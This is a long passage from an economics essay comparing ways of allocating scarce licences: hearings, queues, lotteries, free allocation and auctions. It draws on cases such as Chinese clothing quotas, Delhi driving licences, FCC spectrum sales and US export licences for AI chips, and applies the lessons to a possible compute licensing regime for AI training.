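Officials can also favour firms that have no family ties to a president. In July 2018, the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and by September 2019 they covered almost all of the $550 billion in annual US imports of Chinese goods, according to ProMarket. Companies could ask the Office of the United States Trade Representative for exemptions. The magazine Reason reports that researchers reviewed 7,015 applications, of which the office approved 1,022, about 15 per cent.

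*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the outcome of each application for a tariff exemption with the company's past campaign contributions. Companies that had given to Republicans, who then controlled the executive branch, were more likely to get an exemption, and companies that had given to Democrats were less likely. Companies that reported spending more on lobbying were also more likely to get one.

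The lobbying result is hard to interpret by itself because lobbying can also give officials useful information. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) studies an earlier procedure in which Congress suspended tariffs on particular goods that American manufacturers needed. In their model, firms use both arguments and lobbying spending to show legislators how much is at stake. For example, a company that would save $10 million from a suspension can profitably spend $1 million on lobbying, while one that would save only $500,000 cannot. Legislators can infer from the spending which company needs the suspension more, without anyone doing a favour.

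Donations to the losing party help distinguish between these explanations. If a donation only bought a company the chance to explain its case, giving to Democrats might have been useless under a Republican administration, but it should not have made approval less likely. Better applications don't easily explain the pattern either, since a company rich enough to donate to Democrats could presumably afford good lawyers too. Fotak and colleagues conclude that politicians rewarded supporters and punished opponents.

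Firms don't choose which party to donate to at random, so donors to the two parties may differ in ways that matter for tariff exemptions. If the administration wanted to help a particular kind of manufacturer whose owners tended to support Republicans, those firms would get more exemptions without officials ever looking at a donation record. A refusal after a donation to Democrats therefore makes a political deal more likely, but doesn't prove one.

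In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers say that applications meeting the official criteria also did better. They describe the process as "partially swayed" by political favouritism and caution that their findings cover a single administration.

This evidence is consistent with the earlier finding that contributions rarely change votes in Congress. A vote on a bill is public, and many legislators share responsibility for it. When an agency decides thousands of applications, each one attracts much less attention, and the agency can help one company without helping its competitors. A compute licensing office would probably decide only a few cases a year, so each decision would get more scrutiny, but a single favour would also be worth far more.

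### China's clothing quotas

Neither study of connections directly measures how much a country loses by favouring the wrong firms, but Mobarak and Purbasari have some suggestive evidence. Between 1990 and 1997, the four largest firms' market share rose by 11 percentage points in Indonesia's licensed industries but by only 3 points in the others. The correlation between a firm's productivity and its market share fell from 0.41 to 0.25 in licensed industries, while it rose from 0.23 to 0.29 elsewhere. Efficient firms were therefore losing their advantage where the government controlled imports. But the licensed industries may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to licensing.

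China's textile and clothing exports provide a better test because the same goods faced quotas in only some countries. Until 1 January 2005, the United States, the European Union and Canada limited imports of many kinds of Chinese textiles and clothing. The Chinese government officially divided these quotas among exporters according to their past exports, but political favourites, such as firms run by people affiliated with the army, also received them. Firms could not legally trade their quotas, and some went unused.

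Khandelwal, Schott and Wei (2013), in *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform*, examined customs records broken down by firm, product and destination. Men's cotton pyjamas, for example, faced quotas in the United States and Canada until 2005, but not in the European Union. A change that year only in exports to North America would point to the end of the quotas, while the same change in exports to all three might have come from a new machine or a change in fashion.

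They first worked out what should have happened when the quotas ended if the most productive firms had held the licences, as they would have after an auction. Suppose one firm can make a pair of pyjamas for $4 and another for $8, and a licence costs $2 a pair. The licence raises the efficient firm's cost by half and the other's by a quarter, so the efficient firm should gain most when the quotas end. Since it would already have held a licence, most of the growth should come from existing exporters, and any newcomers should be less efficient firms that could not previously afford a licence.

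When the quotas ended in 2005, exports of the restricted goods rose by 119 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the same range of goods in unrestricted markets. Relative to the unrestricted markets, firms that had already been selling a product to a restricted market lost 12.2 percentage points of market share. State-owned firms as a group lost 14.7 points, while private Chinese firms gained 9.2 and foreign-owned firms 5.5. Newcomers charged about a fifth less than the firms that dropped out. No similar shift took place in the year before the quotas ended.

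Khandelwal and colleagues consider two innocent explanations: that existing exporters lacked the capacity to expand, and that the newcomers were cheap because their clothes were worse. A lack of capacity seems unlikely because existing exporters had known the date for ten years. Most of the newcomers' gains also went to firms that already exported other textile goods and could have run short of capacity too. To adjust for quality, the researchers treated a product as better if it sold more at a given price. After this adjustment, the arrival of new sellers and the departure of old ones still accounted for 68 per cent of the fall in prices.

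Some firms may also have exported more in 2005 because they expected new quotas and wanted a good sales record when the government allocated the quotas. This would have been the same kind of rent-seeking as building factories to get import licences. The United States and the European Union did reimpose some quotas that year, but excluding the products that the United States restricted again did not change the results.

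The productivity gain has to be estimated in two steps, because the customs records don't show how productive each firm was. A separate survey of manufacturers suggests that state-owned textile exporters were only a fifth to a third as productive as private ones. Khandelwal and colleagues multiplied the average (log) productivity of state-owned, private Chinese and foreign-owned firms by the market share that each group gained or lost:

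$$(1.57 \times -0.147) + (3.19 \times 0.092) + (2.73 \times 0.055) \approx 0.213$$

This is a gain of about 21 per cent. To find out how much of it came from better allocation, they simulated the industry with politically allocated quotas, with auctioned quotas and with no quotas. Moving from political allocation to an auction produced 71 per cent of the gain, and abolishing the quotas produced the rest. They therefore estimate that an auction would have raised the industry's productivity by about 15 percentage points without letting China export any more clothes.

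The 71 per cent is the least certain part of the calculation. Nobody knows exactly how officials chose the exporters, so the researchers had to invent a rough political rule and adjust it until the role of new firms in the simulation about matched their role in the real data. A different rule could give a different split. The estimate also covers only productivity. If officials gave quotas to inefficient firms to create jobs in poor provinces, the 15 points are the productivity given up for those jobs, and the government may have thought the trade worthwhile.

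The estimate also does not show how much of the loss came from favouritism. A rule that gives this year's quota to last year's exporters can keep inefficient firms in business even if every official is honest, especially when efficient firms cannot buy them out. Giving incumbents free compute permits would have the same weakness if they could not sell them.

A research summary on VoxEU contrasts the Chinese case with corruption that reduces the harm done by a bad rule. For example, a customs officer who takes a small bribe instead of collecting a high tariff may let more trade through. In China, the way officials handed out the quotas made a costly restriction much worse.

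### Delhi's driving licences

Clothing quotas existed to limit trade, so giving one to the wrong exporter mainly made clothes more expensive. Driving licences, which exist to keep dangerous drivers off the road, are the closest of these cases to a licence for safe AI training because they are based on standards.

Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2007), in *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, followed 822 people in Delhi who wanted a driving licence. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups, offering one a bonus for getting a licence quickly, giving another free driving lessons, and giving the third neither. After people received their licences, the researchers gave them a surprise driving test.

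Both the bonus and the lessons made people more likely to get a licence. But people with the bonus were also more likely to make illegal payments and to get a licence without knowing how to drive. They paid private agents, who knew how to get around the rules, rather than bribing officials directly.

*Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that officials failed many applicants at the driving test whether or not they could drive. Applicants who hired an agent could skip the test. When the researchers sent people to ask agents for their prices, the agents quoted nearly the same price regardless of whether the customer could drive.

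These arrangements make a licence much weaker evidence that its holder can drive. Suppose 100 people apply and half of them can drive. An honest test that passes 90 per cent of good drivers and 10 per cent of bad ones would license 45 good drivers and five bad ones, so 90 per cent of licence holders could drive. Now suppose 60 of the applicants, half of whom can drive, get licences by paying agents, and the other 40 take the honest test. Then 48 good drivers and 32 bad ones would get licences, and only 60 per cent of licence holders could drive. If officials also failed good drivers at random, more good drivers would give up on the test and pay an agent.

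The experiment bears directly on the theory that bribes are efficient because they let people with urgent business go first. The bonus made speed more valuable to a random group of applicants, and that group got licences more often, as the theory predicts. But some of them had paid to avoid the test as well as to move up the queue.

AI developers would have much stronger reasons to hurry than someone offered a bonus for getting a driving licence. They would look for any quick way through a safety review, and might not care whether reviewers saved time by reading faster or by checking less thoroughly. An official could speed up the review honestly by hiring more staff, but the danger arises when the same person can sell a faster review and decide how carefully to check.

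Because the researchers assigned the bonus at random, competence and wealth cannot explain the difference between the groups. This is the strongest design of the four, but it identifies the effect of wanting a licence quickly, not of a bribe or a connection as such. It also measured driving skill rather than accidents, and someone who buys a licence to use as an identity document might never drive.

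It is less certain that the Delhi findings apply to AI. A driving licence office deals with many people its officials will never meet again, and agents can make bribery routine. A compute licensing office would have a few well-known applicants, and several specialists might review each one, so brokers would find it harder to operate. But the public would also find it harder to notice a bad decision, because no test of an AI developer's safety is as quick or as widely accepted as a driving test.

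### Losses that lobbying figures miss

Suharto's relatives probably did not have to outspend anyone to get an import licence, and a Chinese firm with an export quota could often keep it by exporting the same clothes again. This harmed society by keeping better firms from importing or exporting. In Delhi, people who couldn't drive got driving licences through agents, which would have done the same harm if the agents had charged half as much.

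Spending on influence can add to these losses. Mobarak and Purbasari cite a survey by J. Vernon Henderson and Ari Kuncoro, in which Indonesian firms reported that bribes made up over 10 per cent of their costs and that managers spent over 10 per cent of their time smoothing relations with officials to get licences and permits. The amount of time managers lose this way can change without officials choosing any better or worse. For example, a government could save managers' time by banning lobbying but still give licences to the wrong firms.

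The harm from giving a licence to the wrong applicant depends on how much the applicants differ. If five AI developers are equally capable and careful, it matters little to society which one gets the only licence, even if they waste billions competing for it. But if one is much more careful than the others, choosing a different one could do more harm than all the lobbying. The 15 points in China partly reflect the very large gap between state-owned and private firms, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for compute licences.

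A compute licence could suffer from both the Chinese and the Indian problem. If licences are capped, one might go to a developer that makes poor use of it. If the licence is also a safety check, officials might approve a developer that should have failed. Making licences tradable could correct the first mistake, but it would not correct the second unless the buyer had to pass the same check.

These losses would also be difficult to measure. Khandelwal and colleagues could see what unlicensed Chinese firms could do, because those firms exported freely to other markets and then entered the restricted ones in 2005. The researchers in Delhi could themselves test how well licence holders drove. If a government refused a developer permission for a large training run, nobody would see the model it would have made. The nearest substitute might be to use records from before the decision to compare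 how well approved and rejected developers had handled smaller runs that needed no licence.

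## Hearings, queues, lotteries, free allocation and auctions compared

Between 1982 and 1994, the United States allocated mobile phone licences by hearing, then by lottery, and finally by auction. A single government rarely tries three methods on nearly the same asset, so the American record is the best single comparison available. It does not include queues or free allocation to incumbents. The best evidence on those comes from India and the European Union.

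### Hearings for mobile phone licences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) manages the radio frequencies that the American government does not use. For decades it held comparative hearings to decide which applicant would best serve the "public interest". In the early 1980s it had to license the first cellular phone networks, two in each of 734 local markets. It started with hearings for the 30 largest markets.

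*Private Property, Economic Efficiency, and Spectrum Policy* (Fritts 1999) reports that the first round drew more than 200 applications, many of them over 1,000 pages long. The next two rounds drew 344 and 567 applicants. A decision could take more than two years.

The applicants mostly promised the same thing, so small details decided who won. The Los Angeles cellular licence went to a company that proposed 24 cells over one that proposed 23, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless. Its article *Cellular licenses* quotes Jim Dwyer, an industry veteran, who remembered enormous market and engineering studies and decisions that "could have been a toss-up". Litigation delayed some markets until well into the 1990s.

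In Tullock's formula, a contest like this has a high *r*. When officials cannot distinguish the applicants on anything important, a slightly longer study may win the whole market, so every applicant has a reason to commission one.

The FCC reserved one licence in each market for a local telephone company. Where several companies qualified, they often settled among themselves and sent in a single application, the truce that Lake and Linask modelled. This saved a good deal in legal fees and left the FCC with no applicants to choose between. The FCC counted only 52 applications from telephone companies for the 30 largest markets.

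### The cost of written proposals

Research grants provide better figures on what applicants spend, because scientists can report how long a proposal took them. Danielle Herbert and colleagues surveyed applicants to Australia's main medical research fund in 2012 and estimated that scientists spent 550 working years on 3,727 proposals, or about seven weeks on each, at a cost of A$66 million in salaries. The fund rejected about four proposals in five. Scientists who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to succeed.

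Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom (2019) used a contest model to compare the effort scientists put into grant proposals with the value of the funded research. In their model, scientists have ideas of different quality, a better proposal takes more work, and the funder supports the proposals that score highest. A modest effort is enough when the funder can support most applicants, but when it can support only a few, scientists work much harder to stand out, and their total effort can be worth about as much as the research itself. Gross and Bergstrom suggest setting a minimum standard and drawing lots among the proposals that meet it, since nobody then gains from polishing a proposal that is already good enough.

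Their result comes from a model and depends on how much a scientist learns from writing a proposal that fails. If planning an experiment on paper improves the experiment, some of those 550 years were useful.

### The cellular lotteries

In 1981 Congress allowed the FCC to use lotteries but refused to allow auctions. From 1984 to 1989 the FCC drew lots for the remaining 1,408 cellular licences. It received nearly 400,000 applications, about 284 for each licence, according to *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998).

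Applicants were supposed to show that they had the money and skill to build a phone network. Firms known as application mills sold them the engineering plans and financial documents they needed, and Fritts says the FCC gave up screening applications in 1987. Many applicants had no intention of building anything and planned to sell the licence if they won it.

An earlier study by Hazlett and Robert Michaels (1993) estimated the waste at $500 million to $1 billion. The FCC's figure for the cost of preparing applications, cited by Fritts, was nearly $300 million. These estimates imply a cost of $750 to $2,500 per application, so each applicant risked little and the waste came from the large number of applicants.

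Even the highest estimate falls well short of full dissipation, because Hazlett says the Treasury lost several times as much by giving the licences away. Most of the rent went to the lottery winners. If each application cost $2,500 and people could enter as often as they liked, a $10 million licence would attract up to 4,000 entries before the average entry stopped making money. The limit of one entry per person in each market probably helped keep the number down.

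Because winners could sell, the licences did eventually reach companies that wanted to run networks. It took about two years on average, according to Fritts, and the transactions cost an estimated $190 million in 1991 alone. Customers went without service in the meantime. (Fritts also repeats an estimate that delay cost 2 per cent of national product, but it refers to ten years of delay in licensing cellular phones, which can't all be the fault of lotteries that began in 1984.)

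### The auctions of 1994

Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the first one opened on 25 July 1994. It offered ten nationwide paging licences, closed after 47 rounds over five days, and raised $617 million.

A phone company may value licences in neighbouring areas much more as a group than individually. If the FCC sold them in sequence, a bidder would hold back on the early ones for fear of losing the later ones. The FCC therefore offered all the licences at the same time and kept bidding open on every one until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Bidders could switch between similar licences as prices changed, so similar licences tended to end at similar prices. In the first auction, the five largest licences sold for $80 million each.

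Speculators largely disappeared when the FCC replaced lotteries with auctions. One batch of 30 licences in the lotteries had drawn more than 5,000 applications, whereas only 30 firms applied for the first 99 mobile phone licences sold at auction, according to *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 Congressional Budget Office study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore. The FCC spent $49 million on auctions up to 1996, by which time winning bids had passed $20 billion. Auctions were also faster, with an average time from application to award of 233 days, compared with 412 for lotteries and 720 for hearings, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*.

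Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, point out that a higher bid gives the government money to spend, whereas the time lawyers and engineers put into a hearing is lost. They worked for the FCC, which had an interest in praising its own auctions, but Bazelon and colleagues, who had no such interest, reach a similar conclusion. They found only three early resales of the 99 licences, which suggests that most went to companies that wanted to keep them.

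The switch to auctions probably does not explain the whole improvement in speed. The hearings dealt with the biggest and most contested markets, at a time when nobody knew how many people would buy a mobile phone. By 1994 the industry was well established and knew roughly what a licence was worth. The fall in the number of applications is harder to explain in another way, because licences had become more valuable by then and should have attracted more applications.

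### India's queue

A queue seems the simplest fair method because nobody has to judge the applications. India's telecommunications department used one for mobile phone licences, processing applications in order of arrival. A national licence cost 16.6 billion rupees, a price bidders had set in 2001, when few Indians had a mobile phone. By 2007 the market was booming and the department received a large number of applications.

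The department then changed the rules, as the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Issue of Licences and Allocation of 2G Spectrum* (2010) describes. On 24 September 2007 it announced that it would accept applications until 1 October, but it later decided to consider only those received by 25 September. On 10 January 2008 it offered licences to all the successful applicants at once, with less than an hour's notice to collect their offer letters. Priority for spectrum now depended on who met the payment conditions first. Some companies already had bank drafts dated before the department announced the cut-off, and they jumped the queue.

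The auditor found that 85 of the 122 licences went to companies that did not meet the basic conditions and had hidden facts or submitted fictitious documents. The six winners that were new to the industry received spectrum in 81 service areas. By the end of 2009 none of them had started service on the scale their licences required, while established operators were short of spectrum.

How much the government lost is much less certain. Firstpost's *It wasn't about Rs 1.76 lakh cr* lists four estimates by the auditor, ranging from 577 billion to 1.77 trillion rupees, or very roughly $13 billion to $39 billion. The highest, which became famous, is based on prices from a 2010 auction of spectrum for the next generation of phone services. About a fifth of that figure, according to Herald Goa's *CAG Report Floors Raja*, is for extra spectrum for existing operators, which had nothing to do with the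 queue for new licences.

Another estimate uses what foreign investors paid. The Norwegian company Telenor invested 61.2 billion rupees for 67.25 per cent of the wireless business of Unitech, one of the winners. That values the whole business at 91 billion rupees, more than five times the price of its licences. But if Telenor bought newly issued shares, that valuation includes the cash it put in. Without the cash, the business would have been worth about 30 billion rupees, less than twice the licence price, and Unitech said it had already spent 21 billion on it. The telecommunications department similarly objected that the foreign money was meant for building networks.

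A parliamentary committee later called the calculations by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India "untenable" and "unrealistic", according to The Hindu, though its opposition members dissented. The department could also cite the telecoms regulator, which in August 2007 had advised against an auction. But one applicant wrote to the prime minister that November offering far more than the fixed price. In December it sent the telecommunications minister a higher offer, which it promised to raise again if anyone else bid. The auditor valued the December offer at 88 billion rupees for a national licence. The offer was conditional, and the company withdrew it in 2010.

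India's Supreme Court cancelled all 122 licences in February 2012. When the government auctioned spectrum that November, it raised 94 billion rupees, about a third of what it had hoped for, and nobody bid for Delhi or Mumbai. This suggests that the highest estimate was too high for 2008 as well, but it isn't conclusive, because by 2012 the operators were deep in debt, the government had set a very high minimum price, and the cancellations had frightened investors. In 2017 a trial court acquitted the former telecoms minister and his co-defendants of corruption, and prosecutors appealed.

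The queue failed whether or not anyone took a bribe. The fixed price was far below what applicants would pay, so a place near the front was valuable, and officials could move people forward by changing a date. Underpriced queues also attract applicants who are not sure they want what they are applying for. In Texas, for example, companies have asked to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand to the electricity grid, mostly for data centres, which is more than five times the state's record peak demand.

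### Free carbon permits in Europe

The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, requires power stations and factories to hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments had to give away at least 95 per cent of the permits in the first three years and at least 90 per cent in the next five, and they mostly did so according to past emissions.

Electricity companies raised their prices even though they received their permits free, as the laboratory experiments would lead one to expect. The extra revenue was a windfall. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen (2006) estimated that German and Dutch generators passed on to customers 60 to 100 per cent of the permits' value. Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant (2014) found that Spanish generators passed on more than 80 per cent.

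Companies soon began to fight over the formulas. For the second period, Germany gave a coal-fired power station permits for 750 grams of carbon dioxide per unit of electricity and a gas-fired one permits for 365 grams, so a company that built the dirtier plant received about twice as many permits for the same output. Niels Anger and colleagues found that German firms with heavy emissions received more permits if powerful industry associations represented them.

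From 2013 most electricity generators in the EU had to buy their carbon permits at auction. Manufacturers still received free permits, but under benchmarks based on the cleanest tenth of European plants making each product. A steelworks that emitted more than its benchmark had to buy permits for the excess. This reduced the reward for past pollution, but it gave firms a reason to dispute the benchmarks. Poland sued the European Commission for using natural gas as the reference fuel, which put its coal-dependent economy at a disadvantage. It lost the case in 2013.

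Industries at risk of moving abroad received the full benchmark amount of permits free, and most manufacturing qualified. Ralf Martin and colleagues (2014) interviewed managers about how likely their firms were to leave. They concluded that the EU was giving free permits to many firms that would have stayed without them, and that targeting the same number of permits better could have cut the risk of job losses by more than half.

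Some firms also changed how much each plant produced. A plant kept its full free allocation of carbon permits only if its output stayed above half its historical level. Frédéric Branger and colleagues found that in 2012, when demand for cement was low, European companies spread production across their plants so that more of them would pass the threshold. They kept plants running half-idle to keep the permits, much as the Indian manufacturers Krueger described had built idle factories to win import licences.

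The windfalls shrank after 2008, partly because of auctions. The recession and subsidies for wind and solar power also cut emissions, and the price of a permit stayed below €10 for years. Free allocation also had a political purpose that these studies do not measure. Heavy industry might have blocked the whole system if it had been required to pay from the start. A 2023 reform set free permits to end in 2034 for industries such as steel and cement, which a border charge would by then protect from untaxed imports.

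### Number plates in Beijing and Shanghai

China's two largest cities both limit new cars, Shanghai by auctioning number plates and Beijing by lottery. Beijing's lottery began in 2011 with about 240,000 plates a year, which winners may not sell. Entry was free, so people signed up early, and the chance of winning in a given draw fell from about one in ten to less than one in fifty within two years.

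Shanjun Li (2018) compared lotteries and auctions as ways to allocate car licence plates in Beijing. He used car sales in Beijing, Shanghai and two similar cities to estimate what different households would pay for a plate, then simulated both methods. The lottery gave many plates to people who valued them little and refused many who valued them a lot. Li estimated that the net loss in 2012 was at least 30 billion yuan (around $5 billion) and that an auction would have raised 21 billion yuan for the city.

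The lottery put less traffic and pollution on the roads than an auction of the same number of plates would have, because the people who would pay most for a plate tend to be richer, drive further and buy bigger cars. Li counted this benefit and found it too small to make up for the lottery's poor allocation. The answer could be different where the damage is larger. If the AI developer with the highest bid were also the most reckless, a lottery could do less harm than an auction.

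American and Chinese lotteries went wrong in different ways because they had different rules on resale. The FCC let winners sell their licences, which attracted speculators, though resale corrected the allocation after a couple of years. Beijing's ban on resale kept speculators out of its licence-plate lottery, but plates that went to the wrong people stayed with them. A government could allow resale and try to deter speculators by requiring a large deposit, but that would exclude some of the small applicants a lottery is supposed to help.

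The simulation also assumes that everyone obeys the rules. In practice, some winners in Beijing illegally rented out their plates, which would make the real loss smaller than the estimate. Some drivers in Shanghai registered their cars in other provinces to avoid paying.

### Import licences by tender

Australia and New Zealand started selling some of their import licences by tender in the early 1980s. Australia tendered part of its textile, clothing and footwear quotas but still gave most of the quota to established importers based on their past trade. The tenders allowed new importers to obtain licences. They also showed what a licence was worth, which Krueger had to work out from wholesale prices in her study of Turkey.

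The effect of the tenders is hard to separate from that of other reforms. New Zealand was cutting tariffs, floating its currency and abolishing import licences in the same decade, and Australia ended its clothing quotas in 1993. Any gain in efficiency could have come from those changes. The tenders probably did make abolition easier, because an importer that has paid the full value of a licence loses less when the government stops issuing them.

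A quota can do harm even when its licences sell for little in such a tender. Kala Krishna showed around 1990 that the revenue can vanish if one foreign company makes the product. Suppose the company sells shoes for $100 a pair and a quota makes them worth $140 to shops. A licence to import one pair is worth $40 if the company keeps its price at $100, but nothing if it raises its price to $140 and takes the rent itself. When many manufacturers compete, none of them can do this, and the government collects most of the $40. If a government sold licences to import AI chips from a dominant supplier, they might likewise fetch very little.

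### Collusion and weak bidding

Auctions work badly when too few people bid, as New Zealand found in 1990. It sold radio spectrum by sealed bids, set no minimum price, and charged each winner the second-highest bid. John McMillan (1994) reports that one winner bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The sale raised NZ$36 million, though the government had expected NZ$240 million.

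American prices also followed the amount of competition. Bazelon and colleagues measured it by the population that bidders had put down deposits to cover, divided by the population that the licences covered:

| Mobile phone auction | Competition ratio | Price per person, per megahertz |
|---|---|---|
| A and B blocks, 1994–95 | 1.9 | $0.51 |
| C block, 1995–96 | 6.7 | $1.35 (about $0.80 after adjusting for cheap credit) |
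| D, E and F blocks, 1996–97 | 1.7 | $0.33 |

Before the A and B auction, the FCC had allowed potential rivals to form partnerships and kept existing phone companies from bidding in areas they already served, which made competition patchy. The New York licence sold for $0.56 per megahertz per person and the Chicago ones for $1.05, a gap too wide, according to the study, to be explained by differences between the cities. Other differences also affect the comparison between auctions, since the D, E and F licences covered smaller slices of spectrum and investors had just paid for two expensive rounds.

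The FCC banned applicants for the same markets from discussing their bids, but some communicated through the bids themselves. Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz found examples in the D, E and F auction. The phone company US West wanted the licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. When a smaller company, McLeod, kept bidding for it, US West placed bids ending in 378 on licences in Iowa that McLeod had been winning. McLeod understood the threat and gave up on Rochester. Only a few bidders regularly signalled to or punished rivals in this way, but they won more than 40 per cent of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it than others did.

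The FCC later made signalling harder by requiring bidders to choose from a list of round amounts, so they could no longer hide messages in the last digits of a bid. Companies that know one another well can still retaliate by bidding on the licences their rivals want. The risk would be high in any auction with only a handful of frontier AI developers bidding.

### Deep pockets

Small companies often fear that auctions will go to the richest bidder. Kwerel and Strack answer that investors will lend to whoever has the best plan, and that small businesses had won licences in 22 of the FCC's 27 auctions of non-broadcast spectrum. In its 1997 report, the FCC counted 484 small or otherwise favoured bidders among 608 winners.

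Those figures make the auctions look better than they were, because the FCC had helped these bidders a great deal. In the first auction, small firms and businesses owned by women or minorities got only a 25 per cent discount on some of the licences, and none of them won. In the next auction, the FCC raised the discount to 40 per cent for firms owned by women or minorities and let all the favoured bidders pay over ten years. They won the licences intended for them and one more. Competition among them raised their bids enough to cancel the whole discount, so the help cost the Treasury less than it seemed to.

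The help also gave large companies a reason to present themselves as small ones. In the C block auction, which was open only to favoured bidders, big businesses could provide up to 85 per cent of a qualifying company's equity. Critics accused bidders of acting as fronts for them. The largest winner, NextWave, had backing from Qualcomm and Sony. Bazelon and colleagues point out that the winners would have been less able to build networks without this money, so a stricter rule might have left genuine small businesses with licences they could not use.

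A more serious problem, which better access to loans would not solve, is that an established company can outbid a newcomer to keep its monopoly. Suppose the established company earns $10 billion without a rival, and that each company would earn $3 billion if they competed. The newcomer will pay up to $3 billion for a licence, but the established company will pay up to $7 billion to keep it out. The established company wins the auction because competition would have lowered prices for its customers. The usual remedy is a limit on how much one company may hold, such as the one that restricted existing phone companies in the A and B auction. Kwerel and Strack accept that auctions sometimes need such a limit.

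### Overbidding

The C block auction also produced the best-known case of bidders offering too much. Winning bids came to $10.2 billion, and the price per person was more than twice that in the A and B auction. Winners had to put down only 10 per cent, then pay only interest for six years at the government's low borrowing rate. Three large winners, including NextWave, went bankrupt before paying.

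The terms gave companies a reason to bid high. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either $200 million or nothing, with equal chances. A company that must pay in full should bid no more than $100 million. A company that can put down 10 per cent and later abandon the purchase might bid $150 million. It gains $50 million if the licence proves valuable and loses only its $15 million deposit if not. Its average gain is $17.5 million, ignoring interest, even though it bids $50 million more than a company that must pay in full should.

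Kwerel and Strack argue that a bankruptcy mainly hurts investors, because someone else will take over the licence and use it. They add that this doesn't hold if the licence gets stuck in a legal dispute, as NextWave's did. The FCC tried to take back NextWave's licences and resell them, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law did not allow it. Much of the spectrum sat idle during the years of litigation.

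Fritts concludes that winners should have to pay soon after the sale. The F block auction supports this. It offered small firms less generous credit, and its average price, adjusted for the loan terms, was below $0.25. But wireless companies had also lost value by then, so the stricter terms may not have been the only reason for the lower bids.

Kwerel and Strack found no sign that companies recover high bids from their customers, which is a related fear about auctions. Within the same market, phone companies that had received licences free through hearings and lotteries charged no less than those that had bought theirs, and all of them charged as much as customers would pay.

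### Lobbying over the rules

An auction leaves officials little discretion when licences are awarded, so anyone who wants a favour has to get it into the rules beforehand. Broadcasters did this in 1993, when Congress authorised auctions but left out free-to-air television and radio and exempted the renewal of existing licences. Congress later let television stations have their digital licences without bidding. The FCC also kept the New York, Los Angeles and Washington licences out of the A and B auction for three companies it had named as pioneers of the technology, though they had to pay a price based on what the neighbouring licence fetched.

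Hazlett's history suggests that politicians were reluctant to give up discretion. People repeatedly proposed charging for spectrum from 1927 onwards, and the economist Ronald Coase made the full case for auctions in 1959, but Congress refused for decades. Hazlett argues that free licences gave the government influence over what stations broadcast, since the Constitution limited direct control and a station that had paid for its licence would owe nothing in return. Congress eventually allowed auctions mainly for phones and pagers, whose content it had never tried to regulate, and when it badly needed to reduce the deficit.

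The government itself may want bad rules if they raise more revenue. Hazlett and Muñoz (2006), in *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies*, object to judging an auction by its revenue. A monopoly licence will sell for more than one that faces five competitors, but customers pay for the treasury's gain through higher prices. A finance ministry that wanted money from a compute cap would have the same reason to set the cap too tight.

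Attaching public duties to a licence can reduce what bidders will pay for it at auction, because the duties cost money to fulfil. In 2008 the FCC offered a national licence whose buyer would also have had to build a network for the emergency services. It attracted one bid, below the minimum price of $1.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Management*.

### The methods side by side

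The ratings below are judgements based on these cases. They assume that every applicant has already passed any safety check, because none of these methods can replace one.

| Method | Resources wasted | Room for favouritism | Misallocation | Public revenue | Access for entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing or written proposals | High for each applicant | High | Uncertain, since trivial details may decide | Little or none | Open, but expensive |
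| Queue | Low if the dates are fixed, high if it becomes a race | High if officials can change the dates | High | Only the fixed fee | Good for those who hear early |
| Lottery with resale | High if entry is cheap | Low | High at first, then falls as winners sell | Little or none | Equal chance, but speculators crowd in |
| Lottery without resale | Low | Low | High and lasting | Little or none | Equal chance |
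| Free allocation to incumbents | Low if based on old records, higher if current output counts | Moderate, through the formula | Depends on whether holders sell | None | Poor |
| Auction | Low | Low in the sale, moderate in the rules | Usually low, but higher with few bidders or if the highest bidder harms others | High | Depends on finance and on limits for incumbents |

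## United States licences for AI chip exports

American export licences for AI chips are the closest existing equivalent to a compute licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues them through a procedure that resembles a comparative hearing, except that officials judge each application separately and approving one does not oblige them to refuse another. The policy guiding their decisions has changed so often since January 2025 that a company could easily apply under one policy and get its answer under the next.

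### From country quotas to a share of sales

In its last days, the Biden administration adopted a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other adversaries could buy almost none. Most other countries got a quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. BIS would have leaned towards approving applications until a country's quota ran out and refused them after that. Each licence would have left fewer chips for later buyers, which brought the rule closer to a compute cap than any American policy since.

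The quotas never took effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, which had not appeared by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*. Nobody therefore knows whether buyers would have rushed to apply, as India's phone companies did, before their country's quota ran out.

China had faced separate restrictions since 2022, and Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 and the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. Officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Four months later, the two companies agreed to give the government 15 per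 cent of their revenue from selling these chips in China in return for licences.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue. It also suggests that Congress could examine whether the government has the authority to collect that revenue. This authority is open to question because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs the licences, forbids fees for considering an application.

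A revenue share moves some of the rent from the seller to the public. But every applicant pays the same rate, so the charge does not help identify the best applicant, which an auction might do. The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

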